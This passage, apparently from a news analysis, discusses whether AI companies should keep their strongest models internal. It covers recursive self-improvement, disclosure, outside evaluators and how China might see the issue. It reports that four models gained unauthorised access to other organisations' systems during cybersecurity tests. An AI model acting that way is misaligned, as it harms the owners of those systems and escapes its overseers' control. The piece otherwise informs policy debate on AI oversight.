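Some people at the companies think the companies should stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. In the version Mills describes, outsiders would still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This might reassure a foreign government that mainly feared that criminals or enemy spies would use the models, which were among Chen Yixin's worries, because fewer people could attempt such uses.

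Keeping a model inside a company does not prevent every danger. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reported in October that the company had disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

A government that feared a recursion would have more reason to worry, because a recursion doesn't require releasing models to the public. CNAS notes that the leading laboratories already use their models to write code for the next ones. A company that stopped serving customers with its best model could also give more computing power to research. If it had been using 60% of its capacity for customers and 40% for research, moving all of it to research would give research two and a half times as much computing power.

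The company would also have to explain how it planned to earn money from a model it did not sell. CNAS suggests it could use the model to trade shares or design medicines. A rival state might suspect that a company with very powerful AI, enormous computing costs and few visible products was a secret state project, even if the company only wanted to avoid releasing something dangerous.

Outsiders would find such a model hard to examine, but they would probably know it existed. Mills notes that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have already proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other mathematical problems. A foreign government can tell from results like these that the companies have models much better than their public products, but not what else those models can do or how closely people supervise them.

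Companies could reduce the alarm by disclosing more about how they use their models. CNAS recommends that companies tell the government, investors or the public about the risks of internal models, possibly through the reports that listed companies already file with regulators. The evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit could check some of this information. But the evaluators would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them and they were free to report that a recursion had begun.
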